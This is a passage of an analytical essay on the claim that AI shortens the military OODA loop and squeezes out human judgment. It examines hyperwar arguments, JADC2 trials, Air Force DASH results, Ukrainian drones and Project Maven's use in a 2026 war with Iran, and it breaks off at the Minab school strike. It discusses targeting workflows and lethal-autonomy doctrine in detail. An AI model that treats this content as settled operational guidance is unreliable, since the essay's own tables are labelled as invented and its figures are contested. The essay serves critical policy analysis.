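# The claim that AI compresses the military OODA loop and pushes humans out of it

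## Boyd's OODA loop and the hyperwar argument of 2017

The OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) is a model of how people make decisions in a contest with an opponent. John Boyd, a fighter pilot and colonel in the US Air Force, developed it from the 1970s onwards. Soldiers often use the term as shorthand for the decision cycle, meaning the time and steps between noticing something in war and acting on it. *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (2025), a policy note from HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, ranks the loop among the most cited and most debated ideas in modern military thought.

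Since 2017 a number of soldiers, officials and AI entrepreneurs have argued that artificial intelligence is compressing this cycle, and that the shorter cycle will push out human judgment because it is the slowest part left. A person can accept the first claim and reject the second, but the two usually appear together in writing about "hyperwar", in the Pentagon's plan to connect all its sensors and weapons, in the targeting software that grew out of its Project Maven, and in arguments over its rules for autonomous weapons.

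"Removing the human" also needs a definition. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement before it happens. With a human on the loop, the machine engages targets by itself, but a person supervises and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the machine selects and engages targets and no person can intervene in time. A supervisor who has ten seconds to press a stop button is on the loop only if that is long enough to understand what is happening. A faster cycle can therefore move a person from on the loop to out of it without any change in the rules.

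### What Boyd meant by getting inside a loop

Boyd retired in 1975 and spent much of the rest of his life revising a set of briefings that he never turned into a book. Air University Press printed the slides two decades after his death as Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018). The idea began with air combat, where Boyd wanted a fighter that could gain and lose energy faster than its opponent while turning more tightly, so that its pilot could force an attacker to overshoot. He generalised this into the principle that to win, one should operate at a faster tempo than the adversary or, "better yet", get inside the adversary's cycle of observation, orientation, decision and action.

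The faster side gets inside its opponent's loop by changing the situation before the opponent's picture of it has caught up. The opponent then acts on an outdated picture, sees a result that makes no sense, and starts again from further behind. In his slides, Boyd describes the aim as compressing one's own time and stretching out the adversary's, until the adversary both over-reacts and under-reacts to activity that looks threatening and ambiguous at once. Deception and jamming, like speed, can stretch the adversary's time. Boyd's examples include the German blitzkrieg against France, which relied on the Maginot Line, and the American F-86 against the MiG-15 over Korea.

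Much of this was lost as the idea spread. INFORMS (2010), the professional society for operations research, complained that people often reduce Boyd's work to "the shorter OODA loop always wins". Boyd is partly to blame, since he was still describing a plain four-step sequence as late as 1989, according to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, a post on Slightly East of New, a blog about his ideas.

His briefing on command and control, however, had already emphasized orientation, the part of the loop in which people interpret what they observe through experience, culture and analysis. Boyd called it "the most important part of the OODA loop" because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. The diagram he finally drew in 1995 shows the same emphasis. In the corrected version from Air University, the orientation box contains cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experiences, new information,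 and analysis and synthesis. Decision is labeled "hypothesis" and action is labeled "test", with feedback running back to observation. Two more arrows, which Boyd named "implicit guidance and control", run directly from orientation to observation and to action.

The arrow to action matters for the argument about AI because it lets a pilot or a platoon skip the "decide" step and act directly. The orientation that people build up by training and working together makes this shortcut safe. Boyd explains in his briefing that commanders and subordinates who see a situation in similar ways need fewer explicit orders, which reduces both friction and time. On this account, speed comes largely from good orientation, so a force that cuts back on orientation to act faster weakens the source of its speed.

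None of this is a tested law of war. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, reports critics' complaints that the loop adds little beyond air-to-air combat, borrows loosely from physics, and cannot be falsified. Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies at Aberdeen, defends it as a helpful analogy for how commanders think. This defence is reasonable, but an analogy cannot prove that the faster side wins.

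### Allen and Husain's hyperwar

In July 2017 John Allen, a retired Marine general who had commanded NATO's force in Afghanistan, and Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur, published "On Hyperwar" in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the US Naval Institute. They built it around vignettes of future combat. C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017) describes the future they pictured, in which swarms of unmanned weapons on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks find their targets' weak points and attack without waiting for a human decision.

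Allen and Husain gave the older word "hyperwar" a new meaning. They used it for conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop, a phrase quoted from their article in American Security Project's *Hyperwar*, so that a cycle takes next to no time. Their definition combines the claims about speed and human absence, with the absence causing the speed. Husain told C4ISRNET that the point was to shrink the cycle "to nothingness", making it so tight that keeping humans in the loop becomes almost impossible "in most places".

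In the book that followed the article, Husain and Allen base their prediction on the limits of the human brain. People decide slowly and get tired, and a tired mind falls back on instinct. Software does not tire and can be copied onto cheap hardware, so they argue it would give a force an "infinite supply" of decision-making, from the single drone up to the campaign.

The other half of their case is coordination. To mass force at one point, a commander has to work out where the enemy cannot reinforce in time, choose targets, manoeuvre and direct fire. Machines could make all these decisions at once, so a small force could gather, strike and scatter before a larger one responded. Signal delay makes fast air combat difficult by remote control, and an enemy can jam the link, so Husain and Allen want the decision-making on board the aircraft. People would give broad instructions, and machines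 would make thousands of individual decisions with no further input.

The human role in hyperwar is less clear than the definition suggests. In their 2018 follow-up for the U.S. Naval Institute, the two men wrote that autonomous weapons alone do not define hyperwar. They attributed its speed in almost equal parts to AI that analyses intelligence and to AI decision support, which is software that finds or recommends options and leaves the choice to a person. On this account, the cycle gets shorter but humans may well stay in it. Husain had expressed similar reservations in the 2017 interview, saying that pulling the trigger might need a human in the loop for the foreseeable future, particularly in low-intensity conflict, and that the choice to start a war belonged to people. He also said that too little human control, too soon, would put safety at risk, while too much would leave a force at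 the mercy of "tight enemy OODA loops".

Husain (2021), in *AI is Shaping the Future of War*, is less guarded. He wrote that if militaries applied AI to every part of the loop, it could "collapse on itself", and an enemy running a slower loop could not respond. He also sketched how a machine might take over the "decide" step. A program would divide the battlefield into cells of space and time, use sensors to identify the forces in each cell, and compute the ratio of strength between the sides. It would then search for the plan that does the most damage with the least movement and loss, and improve by playing against itself millions of times. Husain is plainly right that no human commander could follow thousands of such ratios as they change. But somebody must first tell the program that attrition is the goal and what counts as strength, and those are questions of orientation that the calculation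 does not answer.

Husain founded and ran SparkCognition, which developed AI for autonomous flight, among other things, and Allen was on its board by 2018. Some of the evidence in Husain's 2021 article comes from the company's own projects. Both men therefore had an interest in selling the kind of systems they predicted every military would have to buy, though this doesn't refute their argument.

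### How the human becomes the bottleneck

The hyperwar argument starts from the claim that AI speeds up sensing and fusion, the merging of data from many sensors into one picture. The human decision, which used to be a small part of the cycle, then becomes the bottleneck. According to the argument, a rival who removes that decision wins, so everyone must remove it.

The first steps in the argument are arithmetic and can be checked with invented numbers. Suppose it takes two hours to find and strike a target: 60 minutes to collect sensor data, 40 to combine it, 10 for a person to decide and 10 to act.

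| Stage (invented figures, in minutes) | Before AI | Faster sensing and fusion | Faster decision as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 60 | 1 | 1 |
| Fusion | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| Human decision | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Action | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Whole cycle | 120 | 22 | 13 |
| Human share of the cycle | 8% | 45% | 8% |

In the old cycle, cutting the decision from ten minutes to one would have saved only 7.5% of the total time, so hardly anyone would have bothered. Once sensing and fusion take a minute each, the same cut saves 41%. A staff officer looking for the next improvement will therefore look at the person making the decision, even though that person is no slower than before.

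Successfully automating the other stages therefore does create pressure to remove the human. But in the same table, the cycle fell from 120 minutes to 22 with a human still approving the strike, so AI can shorten the cycle a great deal while leaving the human in the loop.

The percentages also don't show whether the nine minutes saved would matter to a commander, which depends on the target. A 13-minute cycle is no better than a 22-minute one against a parked launcher that will stay put for an hour, and both are too slow against a missile that lands in two minutes. Once the decision takes only a minute, action takes up 77% of the remaining time, because weapons still have to fly. "Near-instantaneous" cycles make sense for electronic warfare and very short-range defences, but much less sense for a strike on something 500 kilometres away.

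### What the human step contributes

Allen and Husain treat the human decision-maker mainly as a source of delay and fatigue. Johnson objects that the human also does the orienting. He grants that machine learning speeds up well-defined work such as sorting intelligence or running logistics. But he argues that war is a different sort of problem, because the enemy reacts, changes the rules and tries to deceive, and because data from past wars can be a poor guide to the next one. There is almost no data on nuclear crises, so a system would have to learn from simulations based on guesses about how the other side thinks.

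Johnson wrote in 2022 about "narrow" AI, systems built for a single task, and conceded that a general AI could complete the whole loop without human help. The models of 2026 are far more general than those he considered, so his list of things machines cannot do is now the weaker part of his case. His points about organisations depend less on what a model can do. One comes from Boyd, who held that the fast rhythm of small units has to fit within the slower rhythm of the levels above them, or the whole organisation loses cohesion. For example, a platoon that can strike in two minutes may commit its government to something before the government knows about it.

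Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay use economics to reach a related conclusion in a 2022 article on prediction and judgment, which Johnson cites. They treat AI as a cheap source of prediction, by which they mean filling in missing information from available data. A decision requires both a prediction of what will happen and a judgment about which outcomes are worth having. The two are complements, like printers and ink, so when the price of one falls, people want more of the other. More predictions create more choices that require someone to decide what matters, which makes human judgment more valuable. Read this way, the ten minutes take up a large part of the shortened cycle because they are the one input that has not become cheap. The argument's weak point is that a hurried force may leave human judgment unused despite its value, or try to supply it in advance as rules for the machine to apply.

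Johnson doubts that prediction and judgment will stay separate in practice. Time pressure and stress make people more prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. The software also controls what its user sees. Johnson cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that a system which selects and arranges information, without disclosing what it left out, has power over a person's "cognitive intake". This bears on the last column of the table. A person who has one minute to approve a target that software found, identified and ranked is still in the loop by definition, but may not be deciding anything, and a rule that only requires approval can't ensure that they are. The second claim seems most likely to come true this way, with humans still approving targets but no longer exercising judgment.

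### The race to remove it, and the flash war

To support the claim that a rival who removes the human will win, Husain relied in 2021 mainly on a long list of foreign drone programmes. Russia had flown 80 drones at once over Syria, Turkish TB2s had destroyed armour and air defences for Azerbaijan, and China had turned jets of 1950s design into unmanned aircraft. Yet Husain describes the TB2s as controlled by pilots hundreds of miles away. These examples show that cheap drones spread quickly and work, but not that anyone gained by taking the human out of the decision.

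Rivals' writings are better evidence for the race. Johnson reports that researchers in *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the Chinese military, expect AI to automate the loop and machines to replace human observation, judgment and action. This forecast is weak evidence of what China has fielded. But forecasts can still drive a race, because if each side believes the other is about to automate, each has a reason to go first and then takes the other's preparations as proof. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, an article from the Marine Corps University, already calls the compression of the loop "inevitable and necessary".

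Sam White, deputy director of the Center for Strategic Leadership at the US Army War College, thinks the change is well under way and that few have noticed how far it has gone. In a November article, White (2026) describes the loop flattening into a line in three stages. First, observation and orientation merge into "recognition", as when an F-35 fuses its sensor feeds into one picture on the pilot's visor. Recognition then gives way to anticipation, in which software forecasts what the enemy will do next. Finally, anticipation and decision merge into prediction, leaving only "predict-act", in which the machine acts when its confidence in its prediction passes a preset threshold. White sees this last stage in some automatic air defences and in Ukrainian drones that steer themselves through the final part of an attack. A person sets the conditions beforehand, an arrangement White calls "humans-before-the-loop".

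A reader who replied to White objected that a fused picture is better observation, and that merging the two steps may bypass orientation without speeding it up. The reader added that a confidence score reflects a model's training data and choices its makers made months or years earlier. This objection strengthens White's warning. A predict-act system enters battle with a fixed orientation, and White expects enemies to feed it false signals that trigger predictable reactions. An opponent who can choose when the machine fires is inside its loop in Boyd's sense, even if the machine runs faster.

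White's larger fear is two such systems facing each other. On 6 May 2010, competing trading algorithms drove the US stock market into the "Flash Crash", which by White's account erased roughly a trillion dollars in minutes, faster than any human could step in. Between nuclear powers, a sensor fault or a planted signal could set off one side's automated response, which would set off the other's, starting an "algorithmic flash war" before any leader knew of a crisis. The differences between markets and militaries mostly make the military case look worse. An exchange can halt trading and cancel trades, but two hostile militaries have no common authority to stop the fighting, and nobody can cancel a strike afterwards. However, no government has to connect its forces as tightly as a stock market, and the scenario requires both sides to have automated the decision to attack.

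Johnson supports the case for a slow human in such a moment by recalling Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 refused to believe an automated warning of an incoming missile. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for a launch. White wants to build some of that hesitation into the machines with circuit-breakers and a default of holding fire when information is uncertain. Commanders would raise confidence thresholds to near-certainty in an unclear crisis and lower them when a force is fighting for survival. In random checks, staff would have to reconstruct a machine's reasoning by hand.

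All of these take time, and advocates of speed reply that adversaries "may not accept the same ceiling" (The Cipher Brief, *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*). If adversaries let a machine run the whole loop, their cycle moves at machine speed while the other side waits for a person. The article limits this argument to decisions where the speed gap between offence and defence is becoming the deciding factor, and leaves planning, intelligence analysis and logistics to people.

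Within those limits the reply is strong, because a ship's captain with ninety seconds before a salvo arrives has no time to deliberate for ten minutes. It is a much weaker reason to automate attack, since an attacker can often choose the moment and deliberate beforehand. It also doesn't address the risk of a flash war. If both sides follow the advice, each gives up the pause in which someone might have discovered that the alarm was false.

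## JADC2 and the effort to shorten the time from sensor to shooter

The Pentagon's main plan for a faster decision cycle is Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), a concept for connecting the sensors and weapons of all the American armed services. Each service had built its own network, and the Army's could not exchange data with the Navy's or the Air Force's. The Department of Defense set out its goals for JADC2 in 2019. In 2023 it extended the concept to allies and renamed it Combined JADC2 (CJADC2). CJADC2 is meant to guide the services' own programs, chiefly the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System, the Army's Project Convergence and the Navy's Project Overmatch.

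Officials compare JADC2 to Uber, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2022). Uber's software matches a passenger with a driver by distance and travel time, and JADC2 software would match a target with the weapon best placed to attack it. Officials argued that commanders in a future war might have only hours, minutes or even seconds for a process that then took several days.

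### One detection, from satellite to cannon

The JADC2 strategy divides command and control into "sense", "make sense" and "act". A Project Convergence live-fire test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona in September 2020 covered all three. According to C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020), low-orbit satellites photographed the battleground (sense) and sent the images to a ground station in Washington state. An AI program called Prometheus combined the data and identified targets, which appeared on a digital map beside friendly units (make sense). A second program, FIRESTORM, compared terrain, distance, available weapons and other threats, and recommended a long-range cannon. Operators approved the choice, and the cannon fired at a target 40 kilometres away (act). Identifying the target and sending the order took less time than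 the shell's flight.

AI saved time in finding the target and pairing it with a weapon. FIRESTORM also kept two units from firing at the same thing, which operators otherwise settled by phone. Human approval came at the end, as Brigadier General Ross Coffman told reporters: "A human then said, Yes, we want to shoot at that target." He added that the technology to remove that human already existed but that the Army would not do so, which makes the human step at Yuma a matter of policy.

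Much of the delay in the older process came from handovers. McGiffin (2024), in *Mission (Command) Complete*, points out that a tank crew can spot, discuss, decide and fire inside one vehicle, while an F-35 and an Army unit need intermediaries just to share what they see. Cutting this lag doesn't reduce the role of the person who decides. But McGiffin, an Army captain teaching at West Point, expects machines to take over more of the loop as they get better at choosing what a commander would want.

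### What "decision advantage" leaves open

The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022) says JADC2 will let American forces "act inside an adversary's decision cycle". The phrase is close to Boyd's, but the summary is mostly about speeding up the commander's own cycle rather than slowing the enemy's.

The officials use "decision advantage" throughout without defining it. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon's JADC2 strategy*, a sceptical news report on the summary, explains it as deciding faster than enemy commanders to steer the conflict. That explanation omits the quality of the decisions. "Speed of relevance", also undefined, presumably means fast enough to matter, which should depend on the target. Without a specified time for any type of target, or a way to estimate the enemy's decision cycle, nobody can tell whether a given time saving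 brings an advantage.

The summary is more concrete about who decides in its passage on training and organisation. The department expects AI tools to create a need for "predetermined, pre-approved, event-driven, bundled authorities". Senior leaders would decide in advance what their subordinates may do if a certain event occurs, so that they don't have to ask when it does. A human would still decide, but while the facts were hypothetical, much like the arrangement White calls "humans-before-the-loop". The summary does not specify whether a person or a program would then judge that the event had occurred.

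The department also relies on mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what they want done and let them work out how. This old practice gains speed without machines, and it fits Boyd's emphasis on shared orientation. McGiffin sees a conflict between mission command and a network that shows commanders everything at once. Commanders delegated because they were too far from the fighting to see it, and the network removes that reason. Faster software could then shift decisions up to a general instead of to a machine, which would leave a human in the loop with less knowledge of the ground and many more decisions to make.

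### From 20 minutes to 20 seconds

The Army's best-known claim for Project Convergence is that it cut sensor-to-shooter time from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. C4ISRNET reported that this was the time from the collection of sensor data to the order to fire, and that it varied with the quality of the network and the number of relays. In Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds*, General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, measured to a slightly later point, when the artillery opened fire, and still gave a figure of "less than 20 seconds." Neither measurement includes the shell's flight or a check on what it hit.

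Ashley Roque, who watched the September event for the defence publisher Janes, wrote in *Lessons learned* that the Army had seemingly met its 20-second goal, but that a series of misfires led people to ask whether the network was a single point of failure. The demonstrations used two sensors, two shooters and two targets at a time, according to the U.S. Army's *Project Convergence aims to accelerate change in modernization efforts*. With so few of each, they hardly tested the software's ability to choose among hundreds, and a firing range has no civilians for it to mistake for soldiers. The test showed that data could pass through a prepared chain in seconds with a person approving the shot, but it couldn't show how long that person would need to judge an unfamiliar target.

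### Software against staff officers

The Air Force ran more informative trials in 2025, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), each of which isolated one part of the decision. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official account, describes the first. Battle managers worked through a simulated combat scenario with their usual tools, then through similar scenarios with software that four companies and an in-house team had written during the event.

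In the second trial, teams chose weapons for targets they had already identified. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* gives the official results, and The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* includes some less favorable ones from Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force. In the third, operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on "courses of action", meaning whole plans for problems such as an airstrike or a disabled Navy ship adrift. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the results.

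| Trial in 2025 | Task | Time taken | Options produced | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April | Decide which actions are possible, permitted and desirable | Seven times shorter with software | Three times as many valid ones with software | Software errors on a par with human errors |
| DASH 2, summer | Match a weapon to a target | About 16 minutes for people, 8 seconds for software | 3 from people, 10 from software | Accuracy officially on a par with people; one tool at 70% valid before a fix |
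| DASH 3, September | Build a course of action | About 19 minutes for people, under 1 minute for software | More from software | 48% viable for people, 97% for the best tool |

The gain in speed is too large to dismiss, and better-prepared software would probably do better, since the tools in the second trial had taken only two weeks to develop. The comparison of quality is less reliable, because the 97% is for the best of several tools, while the 48% is for the human participants in general. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the third trial, gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training, put them under time pressure and replaced the classified data they knew with unclassified approximations. The company with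 the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet in the briefing package beforehand.

Still, people and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and the people forgot or misremembered parts of it under stress. "The computer does not forget," Ohlund said. Advocates of speed can fairly conclude that a slow human plan isn't necessarily a careful one. Ohlund also said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that producing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

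Claude complained that the machine's plans in the second trial "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, the software might propose an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloudy skies. Somebody has to catch such errors after the eight seconds are up. If checking an option takes a minute, ten options take ten minutes, and most of the time saved is gone. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems, or some 300 per problem. Checking 300 at the same rate would take five hours. In practice the software would have to rank them and show only the top few, so the officer would be choosing from a list the software had already narrowed.

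In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of tool in sequence. The first identified things of interest, the second matched them with weapons or other capabilities, and the third produced plans. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, one captain said that a team that had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single tasking could now do five or six in that time. The captain was comparing the team with itself a week earlier, so some of the gain may come from practice. Practice may also explain some of the gain in the first DASH trial, where the run with software always came second. All of these trials were scripted, and none had a real enemy feeding the tools false data.

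### A programme without a yardstick

The gap between these trials and everyday command is wide. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, reported in *Defense Command and Control* (2025) that six years after CJADC2 began, the department still had no framework to guide spending on it or track progress towards its goals. The auditors had read classified planning documents as well as public ones, so secrecy alone does not explain the vagueness of the 2022 summary. Officials at several combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations, could not explain how their own projects contributed to CJADC2. A senior Air Force official told the auditors that most people now saw the original slogan, connecting "every sensor-to-every shooter", as unrealistic and unhelpful.

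Much of the work in operations centres remained what GAO calls "swivel chair" analysis, in which people read data off several screens and type it into another system. Some of the barriers are legal or diplomatic, and faster algorithms don't remove them. Once someone has marked a file as closed to foreigners, the restriction is hard to lift, even when sharing the file would serve American interests. Australia and Japan may each have an agreement to share data with the United States, but they can't join the same network unless they also have an agreement with each other.

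The department accepted two of the auditors' three recommendations and partly accepted the third, on a framework, arguing that its existing process for managing groups of programmes would meet that need as it matured. In March 2026 it in effect made the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, the backbone of CJADC2. The services kept building their own systems alongside it.

Results were better within individual commands. US Central Command told GAO that data-sharing tools from one series of experiments let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had processed 55 targets a day in one operation, and its officials believed that AI could raise this to 5,000, or about one every 17 seconds around the clock. Even with many officers sharing the work, that volume would leave less time for human judgment on each target.

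### The 72-hour air tasking cycle

Seconds matter little if the aircraft needs three days' notice. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examine how American commanders plan air strikes in advance. The timetable dates from the Vietnam War and starts 72 hours before the day of flying:

- Commanders' guidance takes the first 12 hours.
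- Staff then spend about 24 hours developing and ranking targets.
- Choosing weapons and allocating aircraft takes 30 hours, partly overlapping with the work on targets.
- Writing the final orders takes six hours, and units receive them 12 hours before the flying day begins.

A few aircraft stand by for urgent targets, but they can't handle dozens of changes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of the two researchers repeatedly saw General Tommy Franks frustrated by the wait.

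Most of this time goes to coordination. Staff keep target lists in spreadsheets and slides that fall out of sync between headquarters, so someone with an old copy may plan a strike on a building that others have since moved to the no-strike list. No system yet exists to fix this, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco estimate that software like that used by delivery companies could cut the time needed to allocate aircraft from 12 to 18 hours to a few hours, including human review, and make writing the orders almost automatic. They would leave experienced planners to match weapons to targets.

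The main obstacle the researchers found is access to data about the force's own people and equipment. Suppose a target needs four cruise missiles, and a squadron has two available pilots and two F-35s that can each carry two. The software can't assign the mission without data showing that both pilots are qualified to use that missile, and today someone may have to contact the squadron to ask. Human judgment is not the bottleneck in this cycle, and most of the possible time savings wouldn't affect it. But the researchers also warn that leaders impressed by the faster steps may cut the staff and time available for the judgments people still have to make.

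### Delta and the jammed link

Ukraine approached the same problem from the bottom up. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), its Delta software began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in Donbas. Developers added functions as units needed them, such as keeping drones out of each other's way, telling friend from foe and analysing live video with AI. They connected modern sensors first and turned to older systems and NATO standards later. The United States began with a grand design and has spent much of its effort on making old equipment communicate. The comparison is a little unfair to the United States because Ukraine could build from scratch, but Russia also shelved its own 20-year-old counterpart to CJADC2 in favour of tools from the front.

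Ukraine's drones also show a reason to remove the human that has little to do with decision speed. Most drones depend on a continuous radio link to an operator who flies them, identifies the target and orders the strike. Jamming, hills or distance can break the link, and the drone then crashes or drifts off course. This explains much of the appeal of the drones White described, which steer themselves through the last part of an attack. The operator can pick a target while the link holds, and software keeps the drone on it afterwards. The operator can't call off the attack once the link is gone.

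CSIS reports that target recognition and navigation aids are already routine in Ukraine, but that nobody has yet fielded a drone that handles a whole mission by itself. It also cites labour as a motive for autonomy, because a single small attack drone can require three to six people. Neither jamming nor labour, as a motive, depends on humans being slow. A link that no one could jam would remove the first motive without affecting the hyperwar argument.

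JADC2 has the same weakness, since its speed depends on its network. The Congressional Research Service explains that radio links have to balance data volume, delay and resistance to jamming, and that favouring one can weaken the others. The Pentagon's planners expect an enemy to cut their links, and they count on mission command to keep units fighting when that happens. This can work for a platoon or a ship, where an officer is present to decide, but a drone has nobody on board. Its designers have to choose whether to let the attack fail when the link is cut or let software finish it.

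## Project Maven, from drone video to the 2026 war with Iran

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones filmed far more than its analysts could watch. In Iraq and Afghanistan some drones recorded around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. Maven's first task was to label the video using computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, so that analysts could concentrate on what looked important. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir soon took its place.

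The Maven Smart System, which grew out of this work, covers much more than video. By 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. On 9 March 2026, in the second week of the war with Iran, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget. The same order made it the backbone of CJADC2.

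### One target on Maven's screen

A computer-vision model scans live video from a drone or satellite and draws a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. An analyst then checks the label and can compare the video with radar, intercepted signals and written reports on a single map.

Once a user selects the target, an algorithm ranks the available aircraft and other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike in the same program and watches the result through the same sensors. Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the software can then review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this sequence used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

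The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) describes how targets are approved. Someone nominates a target, legal advisers review it, and a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves it. The same steps apply whether a person or a program proposed the target. Maven speeds up the work around these steps, but it also increases the number of targets that can reach the lawyers and the commander at once.

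Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's language model, Claude, onto classified networks, and American forces later used it in Iran while Anthropic and the Pentagon were in a dispute over its terms of use. Analysts can ask such a model questions in ordinary English, have it summarise documents or draft courses of action, and use it to look for patterns across thousands of detections. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats these figures but gives no measurements to support them.

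Accounts differ on whether Claude chose targets in Iran. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Claude, used inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude helps identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. The accounts may differ partly in wording, since a point of interest becomes a target once an officer nominates it. For human control, it matters more whether that officer also looks at places the software did not mark.

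### Twenty people for two thousand

The best-known figure for Maven comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises run by the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. In 2023 and 2024 a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This comparison of headcounts measures labour saved, not how long either cell took over a target, although CSET presents it as evidence that Maven accelerates targeting.

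If the 20-person cell handled as many targets in the same period as the 2,000-person cell of 2003, it had a hundredth of the working time for each. But much of the work in 2003 may have required little judgment. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who was Maven's founding director, said that before such tools people spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If that was true of the 2003 cell, its 2,000 members did as much analysis as 60 people analysing full time. Twenty people with no data to gather could then give each target a third as much analysis as before.

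Cukor's percentages are a rough impression, so this is only a guide to how large the loss might be. CSIS is more confident, and writes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing analytical rigour, but the headcounts do not test that claim.

### A strike every 86 seconds

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026. They had struck 13,000 after 38 days, according to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*. The first figure averages one target every 86 seconds, but that is not the time someone had to review each target.

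Much of the review could have happened earlier. The United States had been preparing targets for a possible war with Iran for decades, a former senior defence official told the Washington Post, and planners added hundreds more in the final weeks. People would also have checked the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). The campaign averaged about 460 targets a day over the first 12 days and about 290 over the remaining 26, which is consistent with the opening strikes drawing on a ready-made list, though a shortage of munitions or tired crews could also explain the slowdown.

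Staff also work in parallel. With 21 analysts on duty at any moment, each could spend half an hour on a target and the group would still finish one every 86 seconds. The general formula is:

**average review time per target = reviewers × working time each ÷ number of targets**

| Invented staffing for 1,000 targets | Working time each | Average time per target |
|---|---|---|
| 20 analysts, on the day | 10 hours | 12 minutes |
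| 20 analysts, over two days | 20 hours | 24 minutes |
| 200 analysts, over two days | 20 hours | 4 hours |
| One commander approving every target | 10 hours | 36 seconds |

If two analysts have to check every target, each gets half the average time. Adding analysts does not give more time to the commander in the last row, who can gain time only by starting earlier or sharing the list with other commanders. The person responsible can therefore spend less than a minute on an approval that follows hours of staff work. Whether that is enough depends on how well the staff did their work and whether they passed on their doubts.

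These figures are invented. The Pentagon has not published how many people reviewed targets, how long they worked, or how many of the first 1,000 targets came from old lists. The New York Times reports that two intelligence agencies have "dozens, even hundreds" of analysts at combatant commands, a range that covers every analyst row in the table. It would also help to know how many targets reviewers rejected, because a reviewer who has four hours for each target but never rejects one may not be exercising much control.

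Preparation helps less as software generates more targets during the fighting. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites reports that the Pentagon hopes to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. At that rate, each of 200 analysts would have 12 minutes per target, with no earlier review to rely on.

The early results favoured the advocates of speed. Ten days into the war, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said that Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83% and ballistic missile attacks by 90%. But according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington by July that the target list was mostly exhausted, and Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department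 official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Boyd wanted speed to leave the enemy confused and unable to respond, and a force can work through its target list without achieving that.

### The school at Minab

On 11 March Cooper praised the military's AI tools in a video, reported in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," he said, adding that the tools could turn work that took hours or days "into seconds". The same day, the New York Times reported that a military investigation had preliminarily found that an American Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first morning of the war. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while Iranian state media reported that 168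 children and 14 adults died.

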